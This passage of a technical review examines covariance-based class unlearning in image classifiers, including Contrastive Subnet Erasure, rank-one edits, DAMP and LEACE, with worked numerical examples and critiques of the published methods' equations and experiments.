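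They therefore search over pairs of values for each class. Each pair gives a different edit based on the covariance statistics, and they keep the edited network with the highest accuracy-based score, $A_r(1 - A_f)$, measured on a sample of training images. They describe this search as necessary and suggest that classes differ in how easily the network confuses them with others.

On ImageNet, Kodge and colleagues' method used about 1,500 images, of which 999 came from retained classes. Averaged over ten target classes, a vision transformer's accuracy fell from 80.6 to 0.2 per cent on the target class and from 80.0 to 78.5 per cent on the retained classes. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which compares squared gradients for each weight, did slightly better when given 9,990 retained images, with 0.2 per cent accuracy on the target class and 79.9 per cent on the retained classes. With only 999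 retained images, it did much worse, with 20.2 per cent on the target class and 55.0 per cent on the retained classes. This is reasonable evidence that feature statistics need less data than importance scores for individual weights, although Kodge and colleagues' method also includes a search over $\alpha$ that can discard bad edits.

Access to retained data doesn't remove the trade-off between retention and forgetting. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, the older method had better retention (76.5 against 73.6 per cent) but higher forget accuracy (1.6 against 0.3 per cent), meaning it forgot less completely.

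These methods assume that the target images and the others occupy different parts of feature space. Kodge and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their method would need changes to forget a random subset of the training images. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) supports the point with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. In networks that had exactly unlearned the target, the eigenvalues clearly separated forgotten from remaining images when the target was a class. The separation was considerably weaker when the target was a set of individual images, because those come from nearly the same distribution as the rest.

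### A ratio in place of a difference

Contrastive Subnet Erasure ranks directions by their variance across target images divided by their variance across non-target images. A direction that varies little across target images can therefore rank high if it hardly varies across non-target images. The published procedure runs separately on each layer and outputs a list of channels.

It begins by putting the channels on a common scale. For a convolutional layer, $h_c(x)$ is channel $c$'s grid for image $x$, averaged to one number. Pramanik and colleagues compute the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of each channel over the target and non-target images together and set

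$$\tilde h_c(x) = \frac{h_c(x) - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}.$$

Dividing by $\sigma_c$ prevents a channel with large raw values from dominating the scores merely because of its units. A constant of $10^{-6}$ inside the square root for $\sigma_c$ prevents division by zero.

Next come two matrices, each an average over one set of images:

$$M_t = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{x \in D_t}\tilde h(x)\tilde h(x)^\top, \qquad M_b = \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{x \in D_b}\tilde h(x)\tilde h(x)^\top$$

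Here $D_t$ is the target set with $n_t$ images and $D_b$ the non-target set with $n_b$. For a unit vector $v$, the number $v^\top M_t v$ is the target images' average squared value along $v$. Dividing by the same quantity for $M_b$ gives the ratio of interest, but some directions may have almost no non-target variance, and the ratio would explode there. With 500 non-target images and 512 channels, at least 12 directions have exactly none. The ridge term deals with this by adding a small constant to the diagonal:

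$$\tilde M_b = M_b + \delta I, \qquad \delta = 0.01\cdot\frac{\operatorname{tr}(M_b)}{d}$$

The trace $\operatorname{tr}(M_b)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $d$ the number of channels, so the constant is one hundredth of the average non-target variance per channel. The ratio becomes

$$\rho(v) = \frac{v^\top M_t v}{v^\top \tilde M_b v}.$$

At a maximum the gradient is zero. Differentiating the quotient and multiplying out the positive factors gives

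$$M_t v = \rho\,\tilde M_b v,$$

the generalised eigenproblem. Its solutions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ have ratios $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots$, and $v_1$ maximises the ratio over all directions. One can also reach the same answer by whitening, which means rescaling the space with $\tilde M_b^{-1/2}$ until the regularised non-target variance is 1 in every direction. The problem then reduces to finding the ordinary eigenvectors of the rescaled target matrix.

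The method keeps the leading $k$ eigenvectors, where $k$ is the smaller of 50 and 0.3 times the number of channels, rounded down. For the four channel widths of a ResNet-18, which are 64, 128, 256 and 512, this gives 19, 38, 50 and 50. Each eigenvector mixes many channels, so a salience score distributes its ratio among them:

$$s_c = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\rho_j\,v_j[c]^2$$

In this formula, every eigenvector has length 1, so its squared entries add up to 1 and the scores of all channels add up to $\rho_1 + \dots + \rho_k$. The final step is to sort the channels by score and select the smallest set whose scores make up at least 85 per cent of the total. Pramanik and colleagues used these settings for all three network types.

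### The selection on two channels

Suppose that the two sets have equal size, that the channels are uncorrelated, and that the standardised variances are 1.6 and 1.0 for target images and 0.4 and 1.0 for non-target images. Channel 1 could detect tail fins and channel 2 sky. The non-target variances average 0.7, so the ridge term is 0.007, and each eigenvector lies along one channel:

$$\rho_1 = \frac{1.6}{0.407} \approx 3.93, \qquad \rho_2 = \frac{1.0}{1.007} \approx 0.99$$

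If we keep only the first eigenvector, channel 1 has all the salience, so the method selects it alone. If we keep both, the scores are 3.93 and 0.99. Channel 1 then holds 79.8 per cent of the total, which is below the 85 per cent threshold, so the method also selects channel 2, the sky channel, even though target images vary no more along it than other images do.

(The published fraction of 0.3 would round down to zero eigenvectors here, so the example sets the number by hand.)

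Coverage is measured by salience, including what the last few eigenvectors contribute. The published rule does not drop eigenvectors with a ratio near or below 1. In a layer of 64 channels it keeps 19, and whether the nineteenth still carries any information about airplanes depends on the data. A cut-off on the ratio itself would exclude eigenvectors with low ratios.

The length of the eigenvectors also affects which channels are selected. Numerical libraries commonly scale generalised eigenvectors so that $v^\top\tilde M_b v = 1$. If both eigenvectors were used with that scaling, channel 1 would hold 91 per cent of the salience and the method would select it alone. Pramanik and colleagues specify length 1 in their theoretical discussion but do not specify the scaling in their pseudocode, so someone following only the pseudocode could select different channels.

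Correlated channels raise a harder problem. Suppose channel A responds to sky and tail fins, while channel B responds only to sky. Sky varies equally in both sets, with variance 1, and tail fins vary only among airplanes, also with variance 1. The direction with the highest ratio is close to A minus B, because subtracting B cancels the sky and leaves the tail fins. After standardisation, with sets of equal size, about 60 per cent of the leading eigenvector's salience falls on A and 40 per cent on B. The method would therefore select both channels, even though B carries no information about tail fins. Weakening B makes birds harder to recognise without removing anything specific to airplanes.

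This happens because an eigenvector's entries show how to combine channels to isolate the feature, not where the feature is. Squaring the entries removes the minus sign that distinguishes the two. Pramanik and colleagues say their channel-wise edit approximates an ideal projection when the leading eigenvectors are concentrated on a few channels. The example shows what can happen when they aren't. No published measurement shows how concentrated the eigenvectors are in the edited networks.

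### What the mean contributes

$M_t$ and $M_b$ are second-moment matrices taken around the joint mean of the two sets, so a difference between the sets' means counts as variance in both matrices.

The alternative, centring each set separately, would discard the shift and find only features whose spread differs between the sets. For example, a channel that is always near 2 on airplanes and near 0 on everything else, with the same small scatter in both groups, is an excellent airplane detector. But after separate centring its ratio is 1, the same as for a channel that has nothing to do with airplanes.

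Centring both sets on their joint mean preserves the difference between their means, but whether that helps depends on the sizes of the sets. If the target set has size $n_t$, the non-target set has size $n_b$, and their means differ by $\Delta$ along some channel, then the target mean lies $\frac{n_b}{n_t+n_b}\Delta$ from the joint mean and the non-target mean lies $\frac{n_t}{n_t+n_b}\Delta$ from it. The joint mean is closer to the mean of the larger set, so the smaller set has the larger squared distance.

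In the airplane experiment, the target set has 5,000 images and the non-target set has 1,000. The shift therefore adds 25 times as much to the non-target variance as to the target variance, and it lowers the ratio for the channels that best separate the classes. The table shows this effect for two raw channels, both with a mean of 2 on airplanes and 0 on the comparison images. The "tail fin" channel has variance 1 on airplanes and 0.1 on the comparison images, as expected for a part that only some airplane pictures show. The "steady" channel has variance 0.5 on both. The ratios ignore the small ridge term.

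| Centring and set sizes | Ratio, tail fin | Ratio, steady |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 10 | 1 |
| Joint, equal sizes | 1.8 | 1 |
| Joint, 5,000 airplanes and 1,000 others | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Joint, 5,000 airplanes and 45,000 others | 30 | 6.9 |

When the target and non-target sets are the same size, a difference in their means adds the same amount to both variances and moves every ratio closer to 1. The difference produces a high score only when the non-target set is larger than the target set.

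This is hard to reconcile with the good results that Pramanik and colleagues report. The leading eigenvectors may combine channels so that the mean differences cancel and the spread separates the two sets. Or the code may differ from the equations. The pseudocode calls a function named for the empirical covariance, and standard functions of that kind subtract each set's own mean, which would give the first row of the table. Anyone who reimplements the method has to settle which mean to subtract first, because the choice can move a tail-fin channel from near the top of the ranking to below average. Measuring both sets from the non-target mean would be a simple fix, since the shift would then count only as target variance.

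### Which images to compare with

Pramanik and colleagues tested how the choice of non-target images affects accuracy on test images, using the airplane class and a ResNet-18. They changed only this comparison set.

| Non-target set | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Birds and ships, 5% of each class | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Birds and ships, 10% | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Birds and ships, 15% | 0.02 | 0.94 |
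| Trucks and cats | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| None | 0.02 | 0.76 |

Forgetting is equally strong in every row, so the comparison set only affects how much else the edit destroys. That fits the purpose of the denominator. Trucks and cats seldom appear against a blue background, so using them for comparison makes sky look specific to airplanes. In the two-channel example, if the sky channel's variances were also 1.6 and 0.4, both channels would have a ratio of about 3.96. The ratios would then not show that sky is shared, and with both eigenvectors kept, the method would select both channels.

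Related classes therefore serve the same purpose in this method as matched pictures with and without a blue square did for Shah and colleagues. The comparison images must contain everything in the target images that the edit should leave unchanged. Someone has to choose the related classes, and suitable ones are easier to guess for airplanes than for an arbitrary ImageNet class.

The fall in retain accuracy from 0.93 to 0.81 would confirm the explanation about sky only if most of it came from birds and ships, and Pramanik and colleagues give no figures by class. Picking the default number of channels at random left retain accuracy at 0.84, although it suppressed airplanes less well, with a forget accuracy of 0.15. A badly chosen comparison can evidently reduce accuracy on the other classes more than random selection does.

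The row without a non-target set needs some caution because the equations don't define that case. With no non-target images, there is no $M_b$, and the ridge term, a fraction of the trace of $M_b$, is also undefined. Pramanik and colleagues say the method becomes purely target-driven, but they don't say what replaces the denominator.

Each figure in the table comes from one class on one network, with no measure of variation between runs, so a one-point difference between 10 and 15 per cent means little. The differences of eight to 17 points are harder to attribute to chance.

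### How many images the estimate needs

Retain accuracy drops by eight points when the non-target set shrinks from 1,000 to 500 images. Pramanik and colleagues attribute this to less stable covariance estimates. Another possible explanation is the joint mean, because halving the non-target set also makes the imbalance between the sets worse. With 500 non-target images, a mean shift adds 100 times as much to the non-target variance as to the target variance, up from 25 times with 1,000. Repeating the experiment with both sets weighted equally in the joint mean would distinguish between the two explanations.

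Their supplement also derives error bounds for the estimates. With high probability, the error in either matrix is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/q)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of images in the set and $q$ the permitted probability of failure. The errors in the ratios, eigenvectors and salience scores follow from this one. The derivation assumes that the features in each set have mean zero and are subgaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution or rarer. It also assumes a gap between each of the leading $k$ ratios and the next, and a clear margin between the lowest score inside the selected set and the highest score outside it.

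The assumption that both sets have a mean of zero contradicts the rest of the method. Joint centring achieves this only when the classes have the same average features, and then there is no shift to detect. Requiring gaps between neighbouring ratios is also a strong assumption, because with 50 eigenvectors the bound depends on the smallest of 50 gaps, and ratios far down the list may be almost equal.

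The margin ensures that every channel in the ideal set still ranks above every channel outside it. This does not quite guarantee Pramanik and colleagues' conclusion that the estimated selection matches the ideal one exactly, because the number of channels selected depends on where the running total passes 85 per cent, and a tiny error can move that point by one channel.

For 512 channels and 1,000 images, the square root √(512/1,000) is about 0.7 before applying the unknown constant. The bounds show how the error shrinks with more data, but they don't establish whether 1,000 images are enough.

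A further experiment in the supplement varies "samples per class" over 5, 10, 20 and 50. It reports the same retain accuracies for 5 and 10 samples, 0.85 and 0.93, as the table above has for 5 and 10 per cent, so it is unclear whether the numbers are counts or percentages. If they are percentages, the two experiments agree. If they are counts, 20 images in all are enough to estimate a matrix with 512 rows, even though the square root is then about 5 and the bound guarantees nothing. Twenty images span at most 20 directions, so in the remaining 492 or more the denominator would be the ridge term alone.

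### Using covariance to protect other inputs

Besides helping to choose what to edit, the inverse of the background matrix can shape an edit so that it has little effect on other inputs. Santurkar and colleagues adapted a technique of this kind from image generators. They treat a layer as a memory that turns each input vector, the key, into an output vector, the value. To make a classifier treat snow as road, they paste snow over the road in a picture of a police van, then change one layer's weights so that the snow keys produce the values that the road produced.

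For a linear layer with weights $W$, the problem has an exact solution. Let $k_*$ be the snow key, $v_*$ the road value and $k_1, k_2, \dots$ the keys of ordinary images. The new weights $W'$ must satisfy $W'k_* = v_*$, and among all such weights we want those that change the ordinary outputs least, in total squared length. Setting the derivative of that total to zero under the constraint gives

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}, \qquad C = \sum_i k_ik_i^\top.$$

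The added matrix is one column times one row, hence the name rank-one edit. For any other input $x$, the output changes by the fraction $k_*^\top C^{-1}x \,/\, k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$ of the change for $k_*$.

Suppose the snow key is (1, 1) and ordinary images use the first channel heavily, so that $C$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An input of (1, 0), which uses only the first channel, receives 9 per cent of the change, compared with 50 per cent without $C^{-1}$. Including $C^{-1}$ makes the edit depend mostly on the second channel, which other images rarely use.

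The rank-one edit is closely related to the selection step in Contrastive Subnet Erasure. If the target matrix contains a single vector, $M_t = k_*k_*^\top$, then the leading generalised eigenvector is proportional to $\tilde M_b^{-1}k_*$, which is the direction of the rank-one edit apart from the ridge term and the choice of centring. Both methods favour directions that are large in the target and small in the background. Contrastive Subnet Erasure uses the direction to score channels, while the rank-one edit writes it directly into the weights and so doesn't require attributing the feature to particular channels.

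Santurkar and colleagues extend the method to non-linear layers. They replace $k_*$ with the leading eigenvector of the keys from the marked region and find the output side of the update by numerical optimisation. Their snow edit to the network VGG16 improved accuracy on several kinds of vehicle in snow, even though the only example was a police van. To test for side effects, they measured accuracy on the 246 ImageNet test images that contained snow. It fell from 92.3 to 91.1 per cent, a difference of three images. This check is more demanding than measuring accuracy on all images, because these images contain the concept that was edited. However, the edit replaces one concept with another, so it does not show that a network can do without the first.

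*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) applies the same idea to misleading cues and to backdoors, which are patterns an attacker plants in training images to trigger a chosen label. Its method whitens the keys with $C^{-1/2}$. The dot product of two whitened keys is $k^\top C^{-1}x$, so whitening gives the same protection as the formula above.

When the key lies partly outside the space that the background keys span, adding a small ridge constant $\varepsilon$ to $C$ makes the inverse multiply the outside part by $1/\varepsilon$. That part can then dominate the update, which, according to the paper, interferes with preserving existing memories.

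That conclusion does not follow for the background keys themselves, because the outside part is perpendicular to all of them and so cannot change their outputs. The risk is to inputs missing from the sample. The edit may depend on an incidental detail of the one example picture, in which case it will barely affect other pictures of the same cue and will strongly affect some unrelated ones. The proposed remedy of including images with the cue in the background statistics makes sense on either reading. It is also easy to do for a backdoor, because the poisoned images are already in the training data.

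On CIFAR-10, the edit used one pair of corrupted and cleaned images and reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99.8 to 0.65 per cent, while overall accuracy fell from 94.0 to 93.4 per cent. Fine-tuning the last convolutional layer with one such pair left the success rate at 69.1 per cent. The method also selects which layer to edit, so this comparison doesn't show that whitening alone caused the difference. On ImageNet, the edit lowered overall accuracy by 2.2 points with one pair and by 0.1 with twenty.

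A stricter form of protection bars the edit from the background's directions altogether. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025) uses singular value decomposition to compute a subspace for each retained class at each layer, then projects every unlearning gradient onto the directions perpendicular to all of these subspaces. It uses generated adversarial images instead of real images of the retained classes, and 100 per class were sufficient in its experiments. With many retained classes, however, the combined subspaces can nearly fill a layer, which leaves little room for any edit. Whitening avoids this problem because it penalizes changes along directions the background uses heavily but still allows them.

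## Once the parts are chosen, how is the feature weakened?

After scoring every channel for salience and selecting which ones to weaken, Contrastive Subnet Erasure converts each score into an amount of weakening and edits the weights accordingly. Other methods weaken directions instead of channels, as ESC does just before the classification head. The choice between channels and directions largely determines what else the edit damages.

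### From a score to a strength

For a channel with salience score $s$, Pramanik and colleagues set the strength of the edit to

$$\beta = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{s - 0.1}{s + 0.5}\right),$$

where the clipping turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1. A strength of 0 leaves the channel alone, and a strength of 1 would replace it with a constant. The edit multiplies the channel's deviation from a reference value by $a = 1 - \beta$, which equals $0.6/(s + 0.5)$ for any score of at least 0.1.

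| Salience score | Strength | Share of deviation kept | Share of variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The strength never reaches 1, because the numerator is always 0.6 smaller than the denominator. A score of 59.5 reduces a channel's deviation to 1 per cent of its original size.

The constants 0.1 and 0.5 are the same in every layer, but the scores depend on the layer's width. A layer's scores add up to the sum of its leading variance ratios. In a ResNet-18, 19 ratios are divided among the channels of a 64-channel layer, and 50 among those of a 512-channel layer. If the ratios averaged 5 in both layers, the average score would be 1.48 in the narrow layer and 0.49 in the wide one, and the strengths at those scores would be 0.70 and 0.39.

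For equal ratios, the rule changes early layers more than late ones, even though early layers tend to detect edges and textures that all classes share. Late layers may have larger ratios because their features are more class-specific, which would counteract this effect.

### Why the channel moves towards its mean

The edited value of a channel is

$$h' = \mu + (1-\beta)(h - \mu) = (1-\beta)\,h + \beta\mu,$$

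where $\mu$ is the channel's mean over the target and non-target images together. Shrinking the channel towards zero would be simpler, but it would disturb the next layer on every image. Suppose a channel averages 10 and varies by about 1. Multiplying it by 0.4 lowers its average to 4, a value that the next layer may never have received in training. Moving it towards its mean keeps the average at 10 and shrinks only the variation. This is the part worth shrinking, since a channel with the same value on every image can't help to distinguish airplanes from birds.

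The result depends heavily on which mean the edit uses. In the earlier network with a sky channel and a tail-fin channel, sky adds equally to both scores, so "airplane" leads "bird" by $4t - 1$, where $t$ is the tail-fin value. The airplane picture has $t = 0.5$ and the bird picture has $t = 0$. The table shows "airplane"'s lead after an edit to the tail-fin channel with a score of 5.

| Reference value for tail fin | Airplane picture | Bird picture |
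|---|---|---|
| No edit | +1 | −1 |
| 0, the bird mean | −0.78 | −1 |
| 0.25, the joint mean of equally large sets | +0.11 | −0.11 |
| 0.42, the joint mean with five airplanes per bird | +0.70 | +0.48 |

The edit succeeds when the reference is the bird mean, because the network then labels both pictures "bird". If the reference is the joint mean of equal numbers of bird and airplane pictures, both pictures keep their correct labels by a small margin. If the joint mean includes five airplanes per bird, the network labels both pictures "airplane".

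The last row uses the proportions of the published experiment. Airplanes make up five-sixths of the joint mean there, so the edit moves every non-airplane picture towards the value of a typical airplane. A real network has many channels, and some of them lower the score for "airplane". Pramanik and colleagues report a forget accuracy of 0.02, so the edit as a whole evidently does not turn birds into airplanes, although the equations allow it. Using the non-target mean as the reference would avoid this problem and would also repair the centring in the selection step.

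### Folding the edit into the next layer

If the next layer is linear, with weights $W$ and constants $b$, it computes $z = Wh + b$. Let $A$ be the diagonal matrix of the factors $1 - \beta_c$ and $B$ the diagonal matrix of the strengths $\beta_c$. Substituting the edited channels gives

$$z' = W(Ah + B\mu) + b = (WA)\,h + (b + WB\mu).$$

The edited network therefore needs only new weights $W' = WA$ and new constants $b' = b + WB\mu$. For a single output $k$, this means

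$$w'_{kj} = (1-\beta_j)\,w_{kj}, \qquad b'_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\,\beta_j\,\mu_j.$$

For example, if the tail-fin channel has a score of 1 and a reference value of 0.25, its weight in the airplane score falls from 4 to 1.6, and that score's constant rises from 0 to 0.6. The airplane picture now gets 6 + 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 7.4. Changing the channel's value from 0.5 to 0.35 instead gives the same result, because 6 + 4 × 0.35 is also 7.4.

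The derivation assumes that a linear layer directly follows the edited channels. Normalisation, padding and shortcut connections complicate it.

Pramanik and colleagues write that the method folds its edit into the subsequent layer and leaves task heads unchanged. These can't both be true of the encoder's last set of channels, which feed into the classification head, unless the method skips them. Folding the edit backwards, into the layer that computes the channels, would only partly solve this. Most convolutional layers end by replacing negative values with zero. Multiplying by a positive factor gives the same result before or after that step, but an offset has to be added afterwards, so it can't be folded in.

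### Does the edit apply to all channels or only the selected ones?

The published pseudocode selects the smallest set of channels that accounts for 85 per cent of the salience. It then calculates a strength "for all c", meaning every channel in the layer, and never uses the selected set again. Read literally, it weakens every channel with a score above 0.1, whether or not that channel was selected.

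Other descriptions of the method contradict that reading. According to the abstract, the edit targets "a compact set of channels", and a project summary by Pramanik and colleagues also describes selecting a compact subnetwork and attenuating it.

The supplement's experiments support the same conclusion. When Pramanik and colleagues raised the coverage threshold from 70 to 95 per cent, the share of selected channels rose from 12 to 31 per cent and forget accuracy fell from 0.08 to 0.01. The threshold affects only the selected set, so raising it could change the result only if the edit depends on that set. The code probably sets the strength to zero for every channel outside the set.

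How much this matters depends on the size of the ratios. At the default threshold, the method selects 18 per cent of channels, or about 92 in a layer of 512. The other 420 share 15 per cent of the salience. If the 50 ratios average less than 5.6, the unselected channels have an average score below 0.1, and the rule would barely weaken most of them anyway. If the ratios average 11.2, the average score is 0.2, which corresponds to a strength of 0.14. The effect on one channel would be mild, but it could add up over 420.

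The test with randomly selected channels is harder to explain. Most channels have low scores, so the rule should barely weaken a random selection, and accuracy on the other classes (retain accuracy) should barely drop. But it fell to 0.84, compared with 0.93 for the normal selection. Perhaps that test set the strengths differently.

### Attenuation compared with projection

Suppose the leading eigenvector is spread equally over two channels, so that the target feature lies along $(1, 1)$. The perpendicular direction, $(1, -1)$, separates birds from ships. An image with channel values (3, 1), measured from the reference, consists of (2, 2) along the target direction and (1, −1) along the other. Projection removes the (2, 2) and leaves the (1, −1), which holds all the information that separates birds from ships.

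Attenuation can't do this. It multiplies the two channels by factors $a_1$ and $a_2$, which turns a unit vector along either direction into one of length

$$\sqrt{\frac{a_1^2 + a_2^2}{2}}.$$

The length is the same for both directions, so no choice of factors can weaken the target direction more than the other. If both channels score 5, the image becomes (0.33, 0.11), and the part that separates birds from ships shrinks by 89 per cent along with the target.

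Pramanik and colleagues compare their edit with an ideal projection, which whitens the features and then removes the $k$ leading eigenvectors. The projection lowers the largest ratio of target to non-target variance from $\rho_1$ to $\rho_{k+1}$. They argue in their supplement that attenuation comes close to this ideal when the leading eigenvectors are nearly sparse (each has almost all of its length in a few channels) and the factors are close to 0 on those channels and close to 1 on the rest.

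Even then, the comparison with the ideal is looser than it seems, because attenuation doesn't lower the largest ratio at all. The edit multiplies target and non-target features by the same matrix $A$. Along a direction $v$, and leaving out the ridge term, the ratio after the edit is

$$\frac{v^\top A M_t A v}{v^\top A M_b A v},$$

which is the ratio of the original features along $Av$. Since no factor is ever zero, every original direction is still available as some $Av$, and the maximum stays at $\rho_1$. It would fall only if some factors were exactly zero. Attenuation works because the later layers keep their own weights, so a weaker signal moves their outputs less. A classifier trained afresh on the edited features could in principle scale the signal back up.

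Pramanik and colleagues also prove that attenuation can't increase the largest variance in either set of features. The variance along a particular direction can still increase. For example, if two channels always have equal values, their difference is always zero, but halving one of them makes the difference vary. Their result for single directions assumes that the target channels are uncorrelated. The leading eigenvectors, for which this result is most needed, often violate that assumption because they are differences between correlated channels.

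Attenuation has a practical advantage over projection because it moves each channel to a value between its original value and its mean. Projection can produce values that the network never computed, such as the negative tail-fin value that ESC gave to a bird. Folding the edit into a linear layer's weights is just as easy for projection, although Pramanik and colleagues count it as an advantage of attenuation. If $q$ is the unit vector to remove, then $W(h - qq^\top h) = W(I - qq^\top)h$, so the new weights are $W(I - qq^\top)$.

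### DAMP: a projection built from class means

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) use this kind of update in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*. Their method, DAMP, divides a network into five stages and edits the layer that follows each stage. It needs no gradients through the network and calculates all its statistics once, before changing any weights.

At each stage, DAMP computes the average input to the next layer for every class. If that layer is convolutional, the input is the patch under the filter, as in the method of Kodge and colleagues. The averages for the retained classes become the columns of a matrix $R$. DAMP then looks for the part of the target class's average, $\mu_f$, that no combination of those columns can reproduce:

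$$d = \mu_f - RR^{\dagger}\mu_f, \qquad q = \frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here $R^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $R$, and $RR^\dagger\mu_f$ is the closest point to $\mu_f$ that the retained averages can reach. The difference $d$ is the residual. To remove several classes, the method calculates one residual for each and finds perpendicular unit vectors that span them all. These vectors form the columns of $Q$, and the new weights are

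$$W' = W\left(I - \alpha\,QQ^\top\right).$$

The edit leaves the layer's constants unchanged. At strength $\alpha = 1$, the next layer responds to the average airplane exactly as it would to $RR^\dagger\mu_f$, a blend of the other classes' averages. This seems a sensible aim because a network retrained without a class tends to give that class's images the labels of similar classes.

The strength depends on the stage. Hatami and colleagues train a linear probe, here a logistic regression, to separate the target class from all the others at each stage. If the probe has accuracy $p$ on held-out images and the stage is number $\ell$ of $L$, then

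$$\alpha_\ell = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}(2p - 1)\cdot\frac{\ell}{L}.$$

A probe with 95 per cent accuracy at stage three of five gives a strength of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, while one that does no better than guessing gives zero. The factor $\ell/L$ keeps edits small in early layers, where classes share low-level features, and allows full strength only at the last stage. The last edit, which changes the weights of the classification head, is therefore usually the strongest.

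The formula treats 50 per cent accuracy as chance level. But with ten classes, a probe that always predicted "not airplane" would be right 90 per cent of the time, and the formula would give it a strength of 0.8 before applying the depth factor. Hatami and colleagues train the probe with balanced class weights, which should prevent this.

The supplement to *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* compares the rule with constant strengths between 0 and 1.5. The comparison used a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18, with "frog" from CIFAR-10 as the target class. At low strengths, the networks still recognised many frogs. High strengths did more damage to the other classes, but accuracy on those classes varied by only about three percentage points over the whole range.

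The edit multiplies the next layer's response along $q$ by $1 - \alpha$, so it is no longer a projection when the strength $\alpha$ is above 1. A strength of 1.5, for example, reverses the response's sign and halves its size. Hatami and colleagues describe their rule as free of tunable settings, but in some experiments they raised the strengths by hand. For a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, they added 3.0 to the strength at every stage, which puts each strength between 3 and 4. The edited layers then respond to the target direction two to three times as strongly as before, with the opposite sign. Such an edit may well stop the network from predicting the class, but it makes these layers more sensitive to the feature.

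DAMP also needs a layer with more input dimensions than there are retained classes. The small convolutional network has 128 channels before its classification head. Removing one class of Tiny-ImageNet leaves 199 retained averages, which would normally span all 128 dimensions. The residual is then zero apart from rounding errors, so the last edit has no direction to remove. The layers before the head avoid this because a patch of 3 × 3 positions has nine times as many dimensions as channels.

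DAMP calculates its directions from the original network, so its later edits don't account for how the earlier ones change their inputs. Recomputing the averages after each edit would fix this, but Hatami and colleagues chose not to because it would require repeated passes over the data.

Hatami and colleagues discuss DAMP's reliance on class averages at more length than its other limitations. DAMP assumes that a class's mean describes it well and that classes are mostly linearly separable. Suppose a channel is high on airplanes in the air, low on parked ones, and near the middle on every other class. The airplane average is then also near the middle, so the residual contains nothing from this channel. A variance ratio would easily identify it, because the channel varies far more on airplanes than on any other class. Hatami and colleagues suggest extending DAMP with subspaces that account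 for covariance.

### LEACE: making the averages equal

LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, uses both the means and the covariance. It is a projection with a closed-form formula, so it requires no training. After the edit, no linear classifier that takes the edited layer as input can distinguish target images from the rest better than one that gives every image the same output.

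This guarantee requires only that the two groups have the same mean. A linear classifier's average score over a group is its score at the group's mean. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing every score in the group with that average can't increase the average loss. If the two groups have the same mean, every image then gets the same score. So no linear classifier can have a lower loss than the best constant answer.

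Many edits would make the means equal, and LEACE chooses the one that changes the features least, in average squared distance. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two means, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of all the features. The edit is

$$h' = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

The inverse covariance plays a similar role here to its role in the rank-one edit of Santurkar and colleagues. The fraction measures how much of the target feature an image shows, using correlated channels to cancel what the feature shares with them. The formula then subtracts that amount along $\delta$.

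An example with two correlated channels shows how the three methods differ. Channel A responds to sky and tail fins, and channel B only to sky. Suppose sky has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 on both airplanes and birds. Tail fins, which are independent of sky, have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 on airplanes and are always 0 on birds. The airplane and bird sets are equally large. Contrastive Subnet Erasure keeps only the leading eigenvector. The table shows what each channel contains after the edit, leaving out constants.

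| Edit | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| None | sky + fin | sky |
| Contrastive Subnet Erasure | 0.17 sky + 0.17 fin | 0.28 sky |
| DAMP at full strength | sky + 0.5 fin | sky + 0.5 fin |
| LEACE | sky | sky |

Attenuation removes most of the sky signal together with the tail fins. DAMP keeps the sky, but half of the tail-fin signal remains and has spread to channel B. This happens because DAMP removes (1, −1), the direction perpendicular to the bird average of (2, 2), while tail fins lie along (1, 0). LEACE uses the covariance to identify A minus B as a measure of tail fins alone, and subtracts that difference from channel A.

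The example suits LEACE unusually well because the difference between two channels isolates the feature exactly. LEACE's guarantee also covers only linear classifiers on one layer, and the rest of the network is nonlinear. If a channel had the same mean on airplanes and birds but varied more on airplanes, LEACE would leave it unchanged, and later layers could still use the difference in spread. Contrastive Subnet Erasure would give that channel a high ratio.

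Pramanik and colleagues include LEACE among their baselines and describe it as a projection with a maximum rank of, for example, 64 directions per layer. For one class against the rest, the formula above removes only one direction, so a limit of 64 would have no effect. If their version did remove dozens of directions from every layer, it was a much harsher edit than LEACE, and we could learn little about the original method from its retain accuracy.

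## How well does covariance-guided attenuation work?

Pramanik and colleagues claim in their abstract that Contrastive Subnet Erasure makes a classifier forget the target class more completely than existing methods do, with less harm to the other classes. They make this claim for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and for removing one class or several. The claim rests on a test that defines the class with pictures from one dataset and measures forgetting on pictures from another. The supplement describes this test, but every accuracy in its tables comes from experiments that use only CIFAR-10.

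### Testing on a second dataset

An edit based on CIFAR-10's airplanes might suppress only what those tiny, blurred pictures have in common, so the network could still recognise an airliner in a sharp photograph. Tests within one dataset can't detect this, and few researchers have tested on a second. A table in *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) lists eight earlier unlearning studies and gives no second dataset for any of them.

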